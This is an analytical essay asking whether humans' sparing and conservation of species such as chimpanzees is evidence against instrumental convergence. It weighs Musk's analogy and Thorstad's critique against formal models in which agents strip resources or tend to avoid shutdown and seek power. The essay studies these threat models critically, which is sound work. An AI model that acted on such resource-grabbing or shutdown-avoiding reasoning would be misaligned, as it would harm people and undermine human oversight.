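# Does Human Conservation of Other Species Count Against Instrumental Convergence?

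## The argument from human conservation and the thesis it targets

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as resources, power and survival, serve so many different goals that agents with little else in common will pursue them. Writers on artificial intelligence use it to predict how a very capable AI would behave when nobody knows its goals. Their predictions are usually grim, since even an AI with no grudge against people might take the land, energy and materials they live on. Humans look like a natural test case because they protect many species they could exploit or exterminate. Some people count this as evidence against the thesis. Others reply that it is not, either because humans value nature for its own sake or because humans are too inconsistent to test the thesis.

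### Musk's chimpanzees

The best-known version of the argument comes from Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI. In April 2023 he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build TruthGPT, a chatbot that would try to understand the universe. He argued that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it, as Fortune reported in *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). He used chimpanzees as an example, saying that people could decide to hunt them all down, but "we're actually glad that they exist, and we aspire to protect their habitats". Vatsa quotes the passage in *Elon Musk Plans New AI Platform to Save Humanity from ‘Annihilation’* and finds the analogy somewhat weird.

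Musk returned to the example of chimpanzees in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to him that humans are also trying to understand the universe but are not expanding the range of chimpanzees. Musk answered that humans have made protected zones for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them. Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for once AI had overtaken them. Musk said he thought Grok, xAI's chatbot, would care about expanding human civilisation. A little later he added a separate argument, that wiping out humanity would get an AI very few extra robots or solar cells and would deprive it of the chance to see how humanity develops.

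He used the comparison again in the podcast series *The Builders with Walter Isaacson*, which Allen (2026) previewed in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*. The interview aired on 20 October 2026. *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports Musk as saying that a superintelligent AI might have little interest in ruling people, much as people do not usually go out of their way to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. In the edited version that 虎嗅网 published as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), the chimpanzees live in a nature reserve.

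Musk has given three reasons why the strong might leave the weak alone: they are glad the weak exist, they would gain too little by removing them, or they have no interest in their affairs. Only the first involves caring about chimpanzees. The forest and the reserve also differ, because leaving a forest alone can cost nothing, whereas somebody has to mark out a reserve, guard it and pay the guards. *Sparing* a species means leaving it or its habitat unexploited, for whatever reason. *Conservation* means deliberate effort and expense to keep it in existence. Humans spare chimpanzees when they leave alone a forest that nobody wants, and conserve them when they defend a forest against loggers. Conservation is the more interesting evidence, because neither laziness nor a lack of demand for timber can explain it.

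### The same apes, put to the opposite use

In an earlier interview, which Axios wrote up in *Elon Musk*, Musk drew a different lesson from how humans treat other primates. He said that when one primate species became much smarter than the rest, it "pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat". Few mountain gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain, he said, and even their jungles are so narrowly bounded that they resemble big cages. He called this one possible outcome for humans.

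In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a "gorilla problem": the ancestors of gorillas also accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas' future now depends on what humans allow. Russell asks whether people who build machines smarter than themselves are about to put themselves in the same position. A speaker in a short piece for Big Think explains the gorillas' situation by saying that humans never conspired against them but do not care about them enough. The speaker argues that an AI that did not care about people, and had more power than they did to bring about the future it preferred, would likewise beat them without conspiring.

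The hopeful and gloomy versions of the comparison largely agree about how humans have treated animals. People can clear most of a forest because they want the land, then protect the rest because they want to keep the apes. The gloomy version emphasizes the clearing and the hopeful version the reserve, but both are part of the same history. The comparison therefore settles little until someone specifies how much humans took, how much they left, and why they stopped.

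There is also a good deal of agreement about who is in charge. In an interview with The Economist (*The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026), Musk argued that people will probably not control AI in ten years, since it is hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of humans. When the interviewer reminded him that he had once expected people to end up as pet Labradors at best, he replied that Labradors are pretty happy. He offers the chimpanzee comparison only as a reason to expect that humans will survive.

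### The argument in steps

As an argument about capable agents in general, the comparison looks like this:

1. Humans are far more capable than any other species.
2. Humans could take what those species use: their land, their food, their bodies.
3. Humans often do not take it.
4. So capability does not bring resource-taking.

This argument has a wider target than Musk's version of it. He was defending one particular design, a curious AI, and he told Patel that he was talking about probabilities, not certainties. The blogger thezvi connects Musk's claim to the general thesis in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, where he writes that anyone who offers curiosity as a safeguard has to "explain why your solution works better than instrumental convergence". He also objects that Musk compares humanity with a trivial alternative. People may well be more interesting than rocks, but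 an AI seeking interesting things would compare people with the most interesting thing it could make from the same matter and energy. The same objection applies to chimpanzees. Their forest is no doubt worth more to humans than bare ground, but the harder comparison is with the best farm, mine or city that humans could put there. Conservation is surprising only where people turned down something they had a real use for.

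The problem is in premise 3 and the conclusion, not in premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is true but vague, because "often" gives no rate, and a list of protected species cannot supply one without a matching list of lost species. The conclusion is vague in the same way. If it means that capability does not *always* lead to taking resources, one protected chimpanzee is enough to prove it, and no careful defender of instrumental convergence needs to deny it. If it means that capability does not *tend* to lead to taking resources, then the evidence must also include farms, fisheries and cleared forests, which count against it.

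To count human conduct as evidence against instrumental convergence, the argument also needs the premise that humans would have taken what they in fact left if the thesis were true. Whether that premise holds depends on which version of the thesis is meant, since the versions differ greatly in strength.

### Means, ends and "a wide range of final goals"

A thing has *terminal value* for an agent that wants it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* for an agent that can use it to get something else. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superintelligence, gives an example in *Instrumental Convergence*: drivers have all sorts of destinations, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel sometimes. A driver on the way to see a sister would lose interest in petrol if given an electric car, but would want to see the sister as much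 as before. Someone who doesn't know where any of the drivers are going can still predict that many of them will stop for fuel.

A forest can have both sorts of value at once. A city that drinks from the river below has an instrumental reason to keep the trees standing. A resident who simply wants the gorillas up there to go on living gives the gorillas terminal value. (This is a fact about what the resident wants. Whether gorillas would matter morally if nobody wanted them to exist is another question.)

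The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the prediction about fuel, applied to machines, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against alteration, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they would appear unless something explicitly counteracted them.

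The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) then stated the thesis in the form that later writers usually start from. He wrote that certain instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. By "final goal" he means something an agent values for its own sake.

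Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals but not all of them, and even people who rely on it list exceptions. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, and another that shares its goals with a more capable AI and might destroy itself to leave the stronger system in control. *If Anyone Builds It*, which is about as pessimistic about superintelligence as any source, stresses the "almost" in "almost any goal", because a smarter-than-human AI that cared deeply about people is possible. Finding one agent that leaves resources alone therefore doesn't refute the thesis. Damaging it would take many agents with varied goals that passed up a resource they had a use for, or a reason to think that goals favoring restraint are common.

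Still, the argument from conservation does bear on a real weakness in the thesis. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that Bostrom counsels humility about what a superintelligence would want but not about the means it would choose. The thesis is useful because of that confidence about means. But an observer who knew only that humans were clever and had goals of some sort would have predicted that they would cut down every forest with saleable timber, and would sometimes have been wrong.

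One can also read human conservation of chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence makes agents kinder. That would count against Bostrom's separate orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. But one species with one evolutionary history is weak evidence for a general link between intelligence and kindness. Even if the link held, a kind agent could still collect every resource that its kindness allowed.

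### Three claims of rising strength

Bostrom's sentence joins a claim about usefulness to a claim about behaviour. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them and adds a stronger one:

- *Goal Realization*: there are several things that would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
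- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to such a degree that, if they succeeded, they would disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically.

Thorstad separates the claims because fears of an AI takeover depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, while many authors state and defend only Goal Realization. He thinks the usual arguments, including formal theorems about power-seeking, do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

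Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it. He also values the welfare of other people, fairness and the rule of law, and he will not give these up even for a large gain. An agent has many goals at once, so a fact about what would serve one of them does not settle what the agent will do. How much an agent seeks also matters. Thorstad very much hopes to receive his monthly pay, as most people do. Far fewer people pursue great wealth or power at serious expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity, which most people would find unappealing even if they could have it.

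The example of humans protecting chimpanzees has the same structure as Thorstad's example of not robbing a bank, but it is better evidence in one respect. Thorstad has to stipulate that he would get away with the robbery, whereas humanity as a whole really would get away with exterminating chimpanzees, at least as far as reprisal from the chimpanzees goes.

Conservation does not undermine Goal Realization. The argument from conservation relies on it, because leaving some timber and farmland to chimpanzees shows restraint only if those resources are useful for a wide range of human purposes.

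The argument has only a little force against Goal Pursuit, since humans vigorously pursue land, energy and materials, even in the countries that maintain the reserves. Conservation does weaken the *inference* from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, because it is a real case in which capable agents had a use for something and the power to take it, but in some places did not.

The observation could matter most for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because that claim is about how far agents go. If "other species" replaces "humanity" in the claim, conservation looks like a counterexample, since the agents stopped before they had taken everything. Thorstad suggests that an AI would find the disempowerment of humanity acceptable only if it assigned that outcome far too little disvalue ("catastrophic underweighting"), or valued its other goals so strongly that feasible gains in them outweighed the loss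 ("rapid swamping"). A counterexample would have to rule out both, and human treatment of animals offers likely examples of each. One developer may drain a marsh without considering the frogs, while another may regret harming them but drain it anyway because the houses are worth more. A reserve shows that neither happened on that piece of land, but it is weak evidence about the land next to it.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit uses the word "disempower", which does not require extermination. Chimpanzees in a reserve are alive, but they have no say over where its boundary runs and no way to get one. If a human equivalent of the reserve would count as a permanent catastrophe, then the chimpanzees are evidence against extinction but also an example of the outcome that worries Thorstad's opponents.

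Defenders of instrumental convergence have two standard replies to this argument. The terminal-value reply is that humans value the existence of some species for its own sake, so protecting them is one of the things humans use their resources for, and the thesis gives no reason to expect otherwise. The incoherence reply is that humans are not coherent agents, meaning their choices don't fit one consistent ranking of outcomes, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a coherent agent would do. The first reply explains a given nature reserve as humans getting what they want, whereas the second explains it as humans failing to pursue what they want consistently.

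## When an agent that gathers resources leaves something alone

To judge either reply, we need to know when an agent that wants resources would leave some of them where they are. We can work out much of the answer with simple arithmetic.

### A rule for sparing

Suppose an agent can leave a habitat as it is or convert it into something else, say a farm. If it leaves the habitat, it keeps the terminal value it places on it, *b*, along with the habitat's future usefulness, *u*. If it converts the habitat, it loses both and gets the gain from the farm, *g*, less the cost of taking the land, *c*. So it does better to leave the habitat alone when *b* + *u* is greater than *g* − *c*, or, moving *c* to the other side, when

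*b* + *u* + *c* > *g*

The cost *c* covers more than chainsaws. It includes fines, a damaged reputation, fights with whoever lives there, and time the agent could have spent on something else. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives an everyday example of the cost in time: being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it. An agent that is indifferent to the habitat has *b* = 0. (*b* can also be negative, as it is for a farmer who hates wolves and would pay to be rid of them.)

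Suppose two habitats would each be worth *g* = 10 as a farm. Agent A loves the first habitat (*b* = 12), but has no use for it (*u* = 0) and could take it without effort (*c* = 0). Agent B doesn't care about the second for its own sake (*b* = 0), but draws water from it (*u* = 8) and would have to drain the ground before ploughing it (*c* = 4). In both cases *b* + *u* + *c* = 12, which is more than *g*, so both agents leave their habitats alone. An observer who saw only the intact habitats couldn't tell why.

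Suppose someone now invents a cheap way to purify water, which leaves the second habitat worth only 1 to B, and better machinery cuts the cost of drainage to 0. Nothing changes for A, who never relied on either. B's total drops from 12 to 1, and B clears the land. Then a rise in crop prices doubles *g* to 20. A loves the first habitat as much as before, but 12 is less than 20, so A clears it too.

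| | *b* | *u* | *c* | *b* + *u* + *c* | *g* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A today | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 | spares |
| B today | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 10 | spares |
| A after substitutes and better tools | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 | spares |
| B after substitutes and better tools | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | takes |
| A after the gain doubles | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 20 | takes |

We therefore can't tell why an agent spares something just by seeing it do so, and how long it will continue depends on the reason. B stops when a substitute arrives, while A continues for longer, but only until somebody finds a good enough use for the land. Better tools can also help a habitat. If farmers get twice the crop from their existing fields, the next field may be worth less to them, and *g* falls.

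Horses are a real case of *u* collapsing. After cars arrived, the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910, according to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. A small number of the remaining horses still worked, and people kept others because they loved them. Presumably some owners had resembled A and others B all along, but nobody could have told them apart by counting horses in 1900.

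We can infer a little more about an agent's motives from conservation than from sparing. An agent that holds back only because the land is hard to drain has no reason to stop someone else from draining it, so an agent that pays for guards must want the habitat to survive. That rules out *c* as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show whether the agent values the habitat for its own sake or for some use, such as its water.

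The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne draw a comparison with nation states that is ambiguous in the same way. They write that a power-seeking state need not wipe out all its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other countries. That state would be agent A with a smaller *b*. But states also need trading partners and fear other states' armies, so *u* and *c* could explain their restraint equally well.

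### An agent that does not care about the place

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model around the case where *b* = 0, partly to answer people who expect a powerful AI to leave humanity alone because resources are abundant.

In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources and others produce them, and the agent can use resources from one region for actions in another. It cares only about the final state of each region and follows the plan that gives those states the highest total value. It is indifferent to a region if it values every possible state of that region equally.

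"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it returns at least as many resources as it uses. Building solar panels takes a lot of energy, for example, but the panels eventually produce more than that. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and the resources gained would let it achieve more elsewhere than it possibly could without them. Then every one of its best plans takes resources from the region. A plan that takes nothing from the region does worse elsewhere than one that collects the cheap lunch and uses the gains. Since the agent is indifferent to what happens in the region, the second plan is better overall, so the first can't be one of the best.

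Benson-Tilsen and Soares then relax the assumption that the agent is indifferent to the region. Let *D* be the largest difference between the values the agent gives to any two states of the region. If the proceeds would raise the total elsewhere by more than *D*, every best plan still takes from the region. This happened to agent A when *g* went from 10 to 20, with *D* = 12. When *D* is larger than the gain, the theorem does not apply. People who protect a forest out of love for it fall under this case, so they are not counterexamples to the theorem. Neither is someone who leaves a swamp alone because draining it would take more resources than the land could ever return, since such a swamp offers no cheap lunch.

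In these theorems, though, any action that yields a new resource counts as taking, so an agent that drew water from a river and touched nothing else would satisfy them. To get an agent that strips a region bare, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with at least as many 0s to flip as there are cells in one region, the agent burns all the cells, or all but one, in a region it does not care about.

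That result depends heavily on the set-up. In such a region, an unburnt cell has no use except to be burnt later, so *u* is zero by construction. Many habitats are not like this. A forest that grows back can yield timber every year, so an indifferent agent with a long horizon might keep most of it standing.

The agent also changes the regions it cares about. By the end, each holds at most one 0, because the agent has turned whatever it could into 1s and burnt the rest. An agent that places terminal value on a forest may likewise want to improve it, and what it considers an improvement may not suit whatever lives there.

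Sometimes, however, a valued cell survives only because the agent can burn a worthless one instead. Suppose three usable cells remain, a 1 in a region the agent cares about a little, a 0 in a region it cares about more, and a 0 in the region it cares about most. The agent wants to turn that last 0 into a 1 and needs fuel. It burns the other 0, which is currently worth nothing to it, and keeps the 1. Without the spare 0, it would have burnt the 1. Abundance protected the 1 only because the agent had nothing left to fix. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that abundance elsewhere would not protect the Earth from a powerful and indifferent AI, because a richer source of energy in space is no reason to pass up a second source that also yields a net gain. Likewise, their agent trades with the inhabitants of a region only as long as trade brings in more than force would.

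They acknowledge that no real agent could find the best of all possible plans, and that the real world is not divided into separate regions.

### Keeping options open

We can apply that model only if we know whether the agent cares about a region. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to predict what agents would do without knowing what the agents want.

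The paper's main example is a small maze. The agent starts at a fork, where it can go left into one room, right into another, or into shutdown, a state it can never leave. The left room has two spots. The agent can stay in one of them forever, but it can only visit the other and come back. In the right room, it can stay in either of two spots. A *reward function* gives each place in the maze a numerical reward, and the agent follows the route that collects the most reward over time.

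If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards between matching spots in the two rooms makes going right better, because the agent can do anything in the right room that it could do in the left. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, while some that favour right have no partner that favours left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that left can never win, where the voters are all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different places.

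Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, at least three-quarters of the ways of assigning any given set of reward values make it optimal to avoid shutdown. This is roughly because the maze has four places where the agent can stay forever, and shutdown is only one of them.

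Turner and colleagues define the power of a place as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many reward functions. If each reward is a random draw between 0 and 1, shutdown scores 1/2, the average of a single draw. The right room scores 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. An agent that keeps its options open is seeking power in this sense.

We can't readily infer from this how an agent will treat others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of anyone else around. But they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, takes power away from others.

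Thorstad objects to the vote itself. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else at more than 2, so it will shut itself down. Reshuffling those values among the outcomes may make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it actually has. A defender of the theorem could reply that the agent was lucky to end up with those values, and that a slightly different design would probably have produced an agent that resists shutdown. Thorstad answers with the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, many more of the reshuffles would make him a criminal, yet he is no more dangerous than before.

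He also shows how much depends on the way one counts places. He replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of places that the agent can wander around but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If the network is big enough, counting places implies that most agents will go to Dreamland. Perhaps they really would, in which case it is easy to make them harmless. Otherwise, the number of places is not a good guide to what agents want.

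Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some reshuffles may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they suspect it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may have limited predictive use.

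Thorstad's objection matters for conservation because agents that value forests would be outnumbered in such a count. If we reassign agent A's numbers at random, the 12 will usually go to something other than the habitat. But humans did not get their values at random, so the count is weak evidence about how many agents will turn out like A.

### What extinction closes off

Extinction is hard to undo, so a preference for keeping options open can also protect a species. Turner and colleagues give a small example in which an agent crosses a room that contains a vase. They suggest that optimal agents will tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it would leave them with fewer options. In this case, the theorem that people cite to predict power-seeking also gives some reason to expect restraint.

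Gallow assumes that a superintelligent AI has desires drawn at random, and finds that it would lean towards choices that allow it more choices later. This could favour removing humans, who might threaten its survival, but it could also favour keeping them. Agents who deliberate tend to force more decisions on those around them, so a future without humans might contain fewer choices for the AI. Gallow thinks it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

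He also warns that an option that leads to more choices isn't necessarily safer. Suppose an agent can either end the game safely or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If its desires are random, it is more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible choices. So even an agent that prefers to keep its options open won't necessarily protect itself, let alone gather resources.

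Chimpanzees force few decisions on people, so Gallow's point gives humans only a weak reason to keep them. A stronger reason is that nobody knows everything the chimpanzees' forests contain. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974) shows that when developing a wilderness is irreversible and the benefits of preserving it are uncertain, the prospect of learning more gives preservation extra value, even for someone who does not mind risk. Economists call this *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

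Suppose an agent that does not care about a forest could convert it today for a gain of 10. There is an even chance that the forest contains something worth 16, perhaps a drug, and otherwise it is worth nothing standing. Leaving it standing is worth 8 on average, so converting it looks better. But suppose the agent will learn within a year what the forest contains, and could still convert it then for 9. If it waits, it gets 16 half the time and 9 the other half, an average of 12.5, so it should wait. If it learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth only 9, so the information is worth 3.5.

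Quasi-option value is a form of *u* in the sparing rule. It can make a completely indifferent agent leave a forest alone, but perhaps only for a year, since the agent will convert the forest if there turns out to be no drug. Quasi-option value lasts no longer than the uncertainty behind it, and a more capable agent may resolve that uncertainty sooner. It might also find a way to store what it wants from the forest, such as the gene sequences of everything in it. The agent could then clear the trees without losing anything it could not get back.

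### Buying land in order to leave it alone

For an agent that wants habitats to survive, collecting resources is one of the best ways to protect them. One example is The Nature Conservancy, a conservation organisation that works in 83 countries and territories. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) traces its work back to a stretch of old-growth forest in the Mianus River Gorge in New York State. When the forest faced development, the neighbours offered to buy it. They held bake sales, some took out second mortgages, and they asked the newly formed Conservancy for a loan to help with the rest of the down payment.

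The Conservancy now handles much larger sums, taking in $2.03 billion in the year to June 2025. It spent $206 million on land and easements (legal agreements that limit what an owner may do with land) and $195 million on fundraising and membership. Its income exceeded its spending by $338 million. The Nature Conservancy's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Independent Auditors' Report* lists total assets of $10.36 billion, including $2.57 billion of conservation land, $2.61 billion of easements and $3.79 billion of investments. The Conservancy is two years into a campaign to raise $12 billion by the end of the decade.

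It also seeks influence. It and the Brazilian state of Pará launched a policy that will require ranchers to trace every animal, so that no cattle graze on illegally cleared land. It also has a programme inspired by Seychelles, which refinanced its national debt to fund marine conservation. Its chief financial officer writes that its land, endowment and investments leave it well placed to withstand future uncertainty. Its balance sheet alone could be mistaken for that of a property company with a large investment fund. Under instrumental convergence, we would expect an organisation with almost any large goal to want land, money, influence and its own survival.

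The Conservancy is not a pure case of agent A. Its annual report emphasizes what nature does for people. For example, it says that a water fund the Conservancy helped launch in Quito, Ecuador, has saved $2.15 in treatment costs for every dollar invested. The Conservancy's donors probably have a mixture of motives, but those who love forests and those who need clean water have the same reason to want it to be rich.

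In criticising the theorem about keeping options open, Thorstad remarks that it is compatible with an agent that seeks power in order to save the whales. His point is that seeking power, in that sense, need not be sinister. But the remark also weakens the argument from conservation, because it implies that saving whales is not evidence against power-seeking.

A conserving agent may therefore want resources as much as any other agent does. It can also be coherent. Agent A spares the habitat at *g* = 10 and takes it at *g* = 20, and both choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. Conservation does not even rule out a *resource maximiser*, an agent that always prefers more resources whatever else is lost, because such an agent would pay to guard a forest that returned more than the guards cost. Only conservation that caused a lasting net loss of resources would rule one out, and instrumental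 convergence does not require agents to be resource maximisers. A conserving agent would count against even the modest claim that resources serve a wide range of goals only if it had no use for more land, money or influence. The Nature Conservancy, whose income grew by 11 percent that year, does have a use for them.

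## Why humans spare other species

The terminal-value reply depends on the psychological claim that humans protect other species because they want those species to exist. Under the sparing rule, though, a habitat could also survive because it is useful, because it is hard to take, or because nobody wants anything in it. Each explanation predicts that humans will spare different species and stop for different reasons, so evidence about which species people protect can help distinguish between the explanations.

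| Explanation | Species that humans should spare | What should end the sparing |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | those that supply something people need | a cheaper substitute |
| Costly conflict | those that are expensive to fight and cheap to avoid | cheaper ways of killing them |
| No clash of interests | those that have nothing people want | a new use for their habitat |
| Terminal value | those that people care about, useful or not | a rival use that people care about more |

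### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

One optimistic argument about AI draws on the first three explanations. It holds that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, and that humans and AI probably would too. Bees illustrate mutual benefit. Humans could try to exterminate them, but bees pollinate crops, so people who understand pollination have a reason to leave bees alone and to protect them from other threats. If clever bees had worried in 10,000 BC about the rise of humans, they would have been right that humans were dangerous but would have overrated the danger.

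However, when people protect other species because they are useful, they have reason to protect only as much as they need. A fruit grower needs enough pollinators at blossom time, and a few common species may provide them. That need gives the grower no reason to care about a rare bee on a distant island.

Humans may spare other species because they can avoid them. Jellyfish, for example, sting people, and people kill some of them, but swimming away or diving elsewhere is far easier than clearing the sea of jellyfish. Better weapons need not change this. If people could kill whole schools of jellyfish with electromagnetic energy, the same technology might let a diver kill only the one in the way, leaving no need to kill the rest. Greater capability can make both avoidance and extermination easier, so capability alone does not determine which one the stronger side will choose.

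This reasoning works best when the stronger side only wants to be rid of a nuisance. A farmer who wants the marsh where a frog lives gains nothing by avoiding the frog.

Plankton illustrate indifference. Most people never think about plankton, let alone plan to exterminate them, and the argument's author considers this the commonest relation between species. The author also concedes that indifference can be very destructive. Humans have been indifferent to many rainforest plants and animals in the same way, and have harmed them as a side effect of pursuing other things. (Plankton are useful too, since they feed the fish that people eat. But usefulness gives people a reason to protect a species only once they know about it.)

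The author takes the great number of peaceful relations between species as evidence that catastrophe is rare. But that number includes species, such as deep-sea worms, that humans have never had a reason to disturb. A fairer test would count only species that had something humans wanted, and the record for those is worse. Almost 200 vertebrate species have gone extinct since 1900, at least eight times the rate expected from the fossil record, according to *Noah's Ark in a Warming World* by Moore, Stokes and colleagues.

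### Paying for species that nobody uses

If people value a species terminally, they should be willing to give something up for it even when it does nothing for them. Economists use the term *existence value* for what people would give up for a species to exist even if they never use or see it. They usually measure it with surveys, in which they describe a programme that would save a species and ask whether the household would pay, say, $20 a year in extra tax to fund it.

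Richardson and Loomis (2009), in *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species*, pooled 67 estimates of this kind from 31 American studies. In 2006 dollars, households said they would pay an average of $81 a year for salmon and steelhead (a seagoing trout), $65 for owls, $39 for bald eagles, $19 for sea turtles and $8 for the striped shiner, a small fish.

Those figures mix existence value with use value, since people catch salmon and travel to see eagles. Richardson and Loomis therefore compared species that people eat, hunt or view with species that have none of these uses. Their statistical analysis found that households would pay about $40 less for a species without uses. For a fish that would otherwise disappear completely, their equation gives about $48 a year if people use the fish and about $9 if they don't. These estimates suggest that people do value a fish's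 existence, but at less than a fifth of what they would pay for a fish they use.

That split is very rough. Only about ten of the 67 estimates concern species without uses, and the same equation gives a land mammal without uses a negative value, which makes little sense. Species without uses also tend to be obscure, so some of the $40 may reflect unfamiliarity.

In another version of the analysis, people would also pay 115 to 180 percent more for "charismatic" species (large, attractive vertebrates) than for others. A separate review of such studies by Amuakwa Mensah found that the threat to a species and its charisma combine to raise what people will pay. This pattern is more likely if people value species for their own sake than if they value them for their usefulness, though attractive animals also draw tourists.

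People outside the United States are also willing to pay to protect other species. Pannell and colleagues pooled 109 estimates from 47 studies in 19 countries in *The worth of wildlife*. The average household was willing to make payments with a total present value of $414, in 2016 dollars, for a threatened species.

Moore and colleagues compared survey answers about willingness to pay with actual government spending for 36 species protected by the US Endangered Species Act. For most of these species, the total that households said they would pay was 10 to 100 times what federal and state agencies spent directly. Even when Moore and colleagues counted only households living near a species, willingness to pay exceeded spending for about 90 percent of the species. Governments may spend much less on wildlife than voters would like, or people may be more generous in surveys than they would be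 with their taxes. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, and direct spending also leaves out what protection costs landowners and industry.

People can oppose a conservation plan when its cost to them is vivid. Researchers asked residents near the habitat of the Steller sea lion about a plan that would close local fishing grounds, and the residents' answers implied a negative value for the plan. They may have liked sea lions as much as anyone else, but they stood to lose income.

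The surveys also cover a narrow range of life. The 36 species include one plant, three invertebrates and no amphibians, so we know almost nothing about the existence value of organisms such as beetles and mosses.

### Where the money goes

Spending is better evidence than survey answers because it requires giving up something else. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 produces unusually good records. Officials decide whether to list a species as endangered or threatened, and agencies report each year what they spent on each listed species. Since 1982, the law has required officials to base listing decisions on scientific grounds alone.

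In the 1990s, economists began to look for the real priorities in these records. Metrick and Weitzman (1996) found in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* that "visceral" traits, such as a species' size and whether people think of it as a higher form of life, mattered much more than "scientific" ones, such as how endangered it is and how few close relatives it has.

Borck, in *Decision-Making in Endangered Species Management*, repeated the analysis with more vertebrates and data from 1989 to 1997. Among animals 55 centimetres long at the second-highest of five risk levels, the chance of being on the list was 72 percent for a bird, 64 percent for a reptile, 59 percent for a mammal, 38 percent for a fish and 17 percent for an amphibian. Borck also found that the more endangered listed species received less money. Metrick and Weitzman had found the same and suspected that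 charisma was the reason. People may look after appealing animals earlier, so these animals are less endangered when they are listed but still attract more money.

The later data of Moore and colleagues, which run from 1993 to 2016 and include plants and invertebrates, show a somewhat different pattern. Officials were much more likely to list species at greater risk, and spending rose by about 15 percent with each step up the government's three-point threat scale. Moore and colleagues found no clear favourites among the vertebrates, but a sharp divide between vertebrates and all other species. At equal risk, an invertebrate's odds of listing were about a tenth of a mammal's. They estimate that direct spending over a century has a present value of about $108 million for a listed bird species, $74 million for a mammal, $8 million for an invertebrate and $3.5 million for a plant.

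Usefulness does not easily explain which species people most want to save. Plants and insects provide most of what people call nature's services, such as pollinating crops and holding soil in place. But when the policy specialist Donald Coursey asked Americans how important it was to save each of 247 endangered or threatened land animals, they ranked bald eagles, whooping cranes and grizzly bears highest and rats, bats, beetles and mussels lowest, High Country News reported. Yet bats eat insects that damage crops, and grizzlies sometimes eat livestock. Federal spending followed similar preferences, with nearly $5 million going to the recovery of a single Florida panther.

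People also don't seem to be preserving a genetic library in case it proves useful later. Harvard Magazine (1999) reported that the northern spotted owl received $26.4 million in government aid over three years, although it is a subspecies with close relatives in little danger. Moore and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured species with an unusual evolutionary history when deciding what to list.

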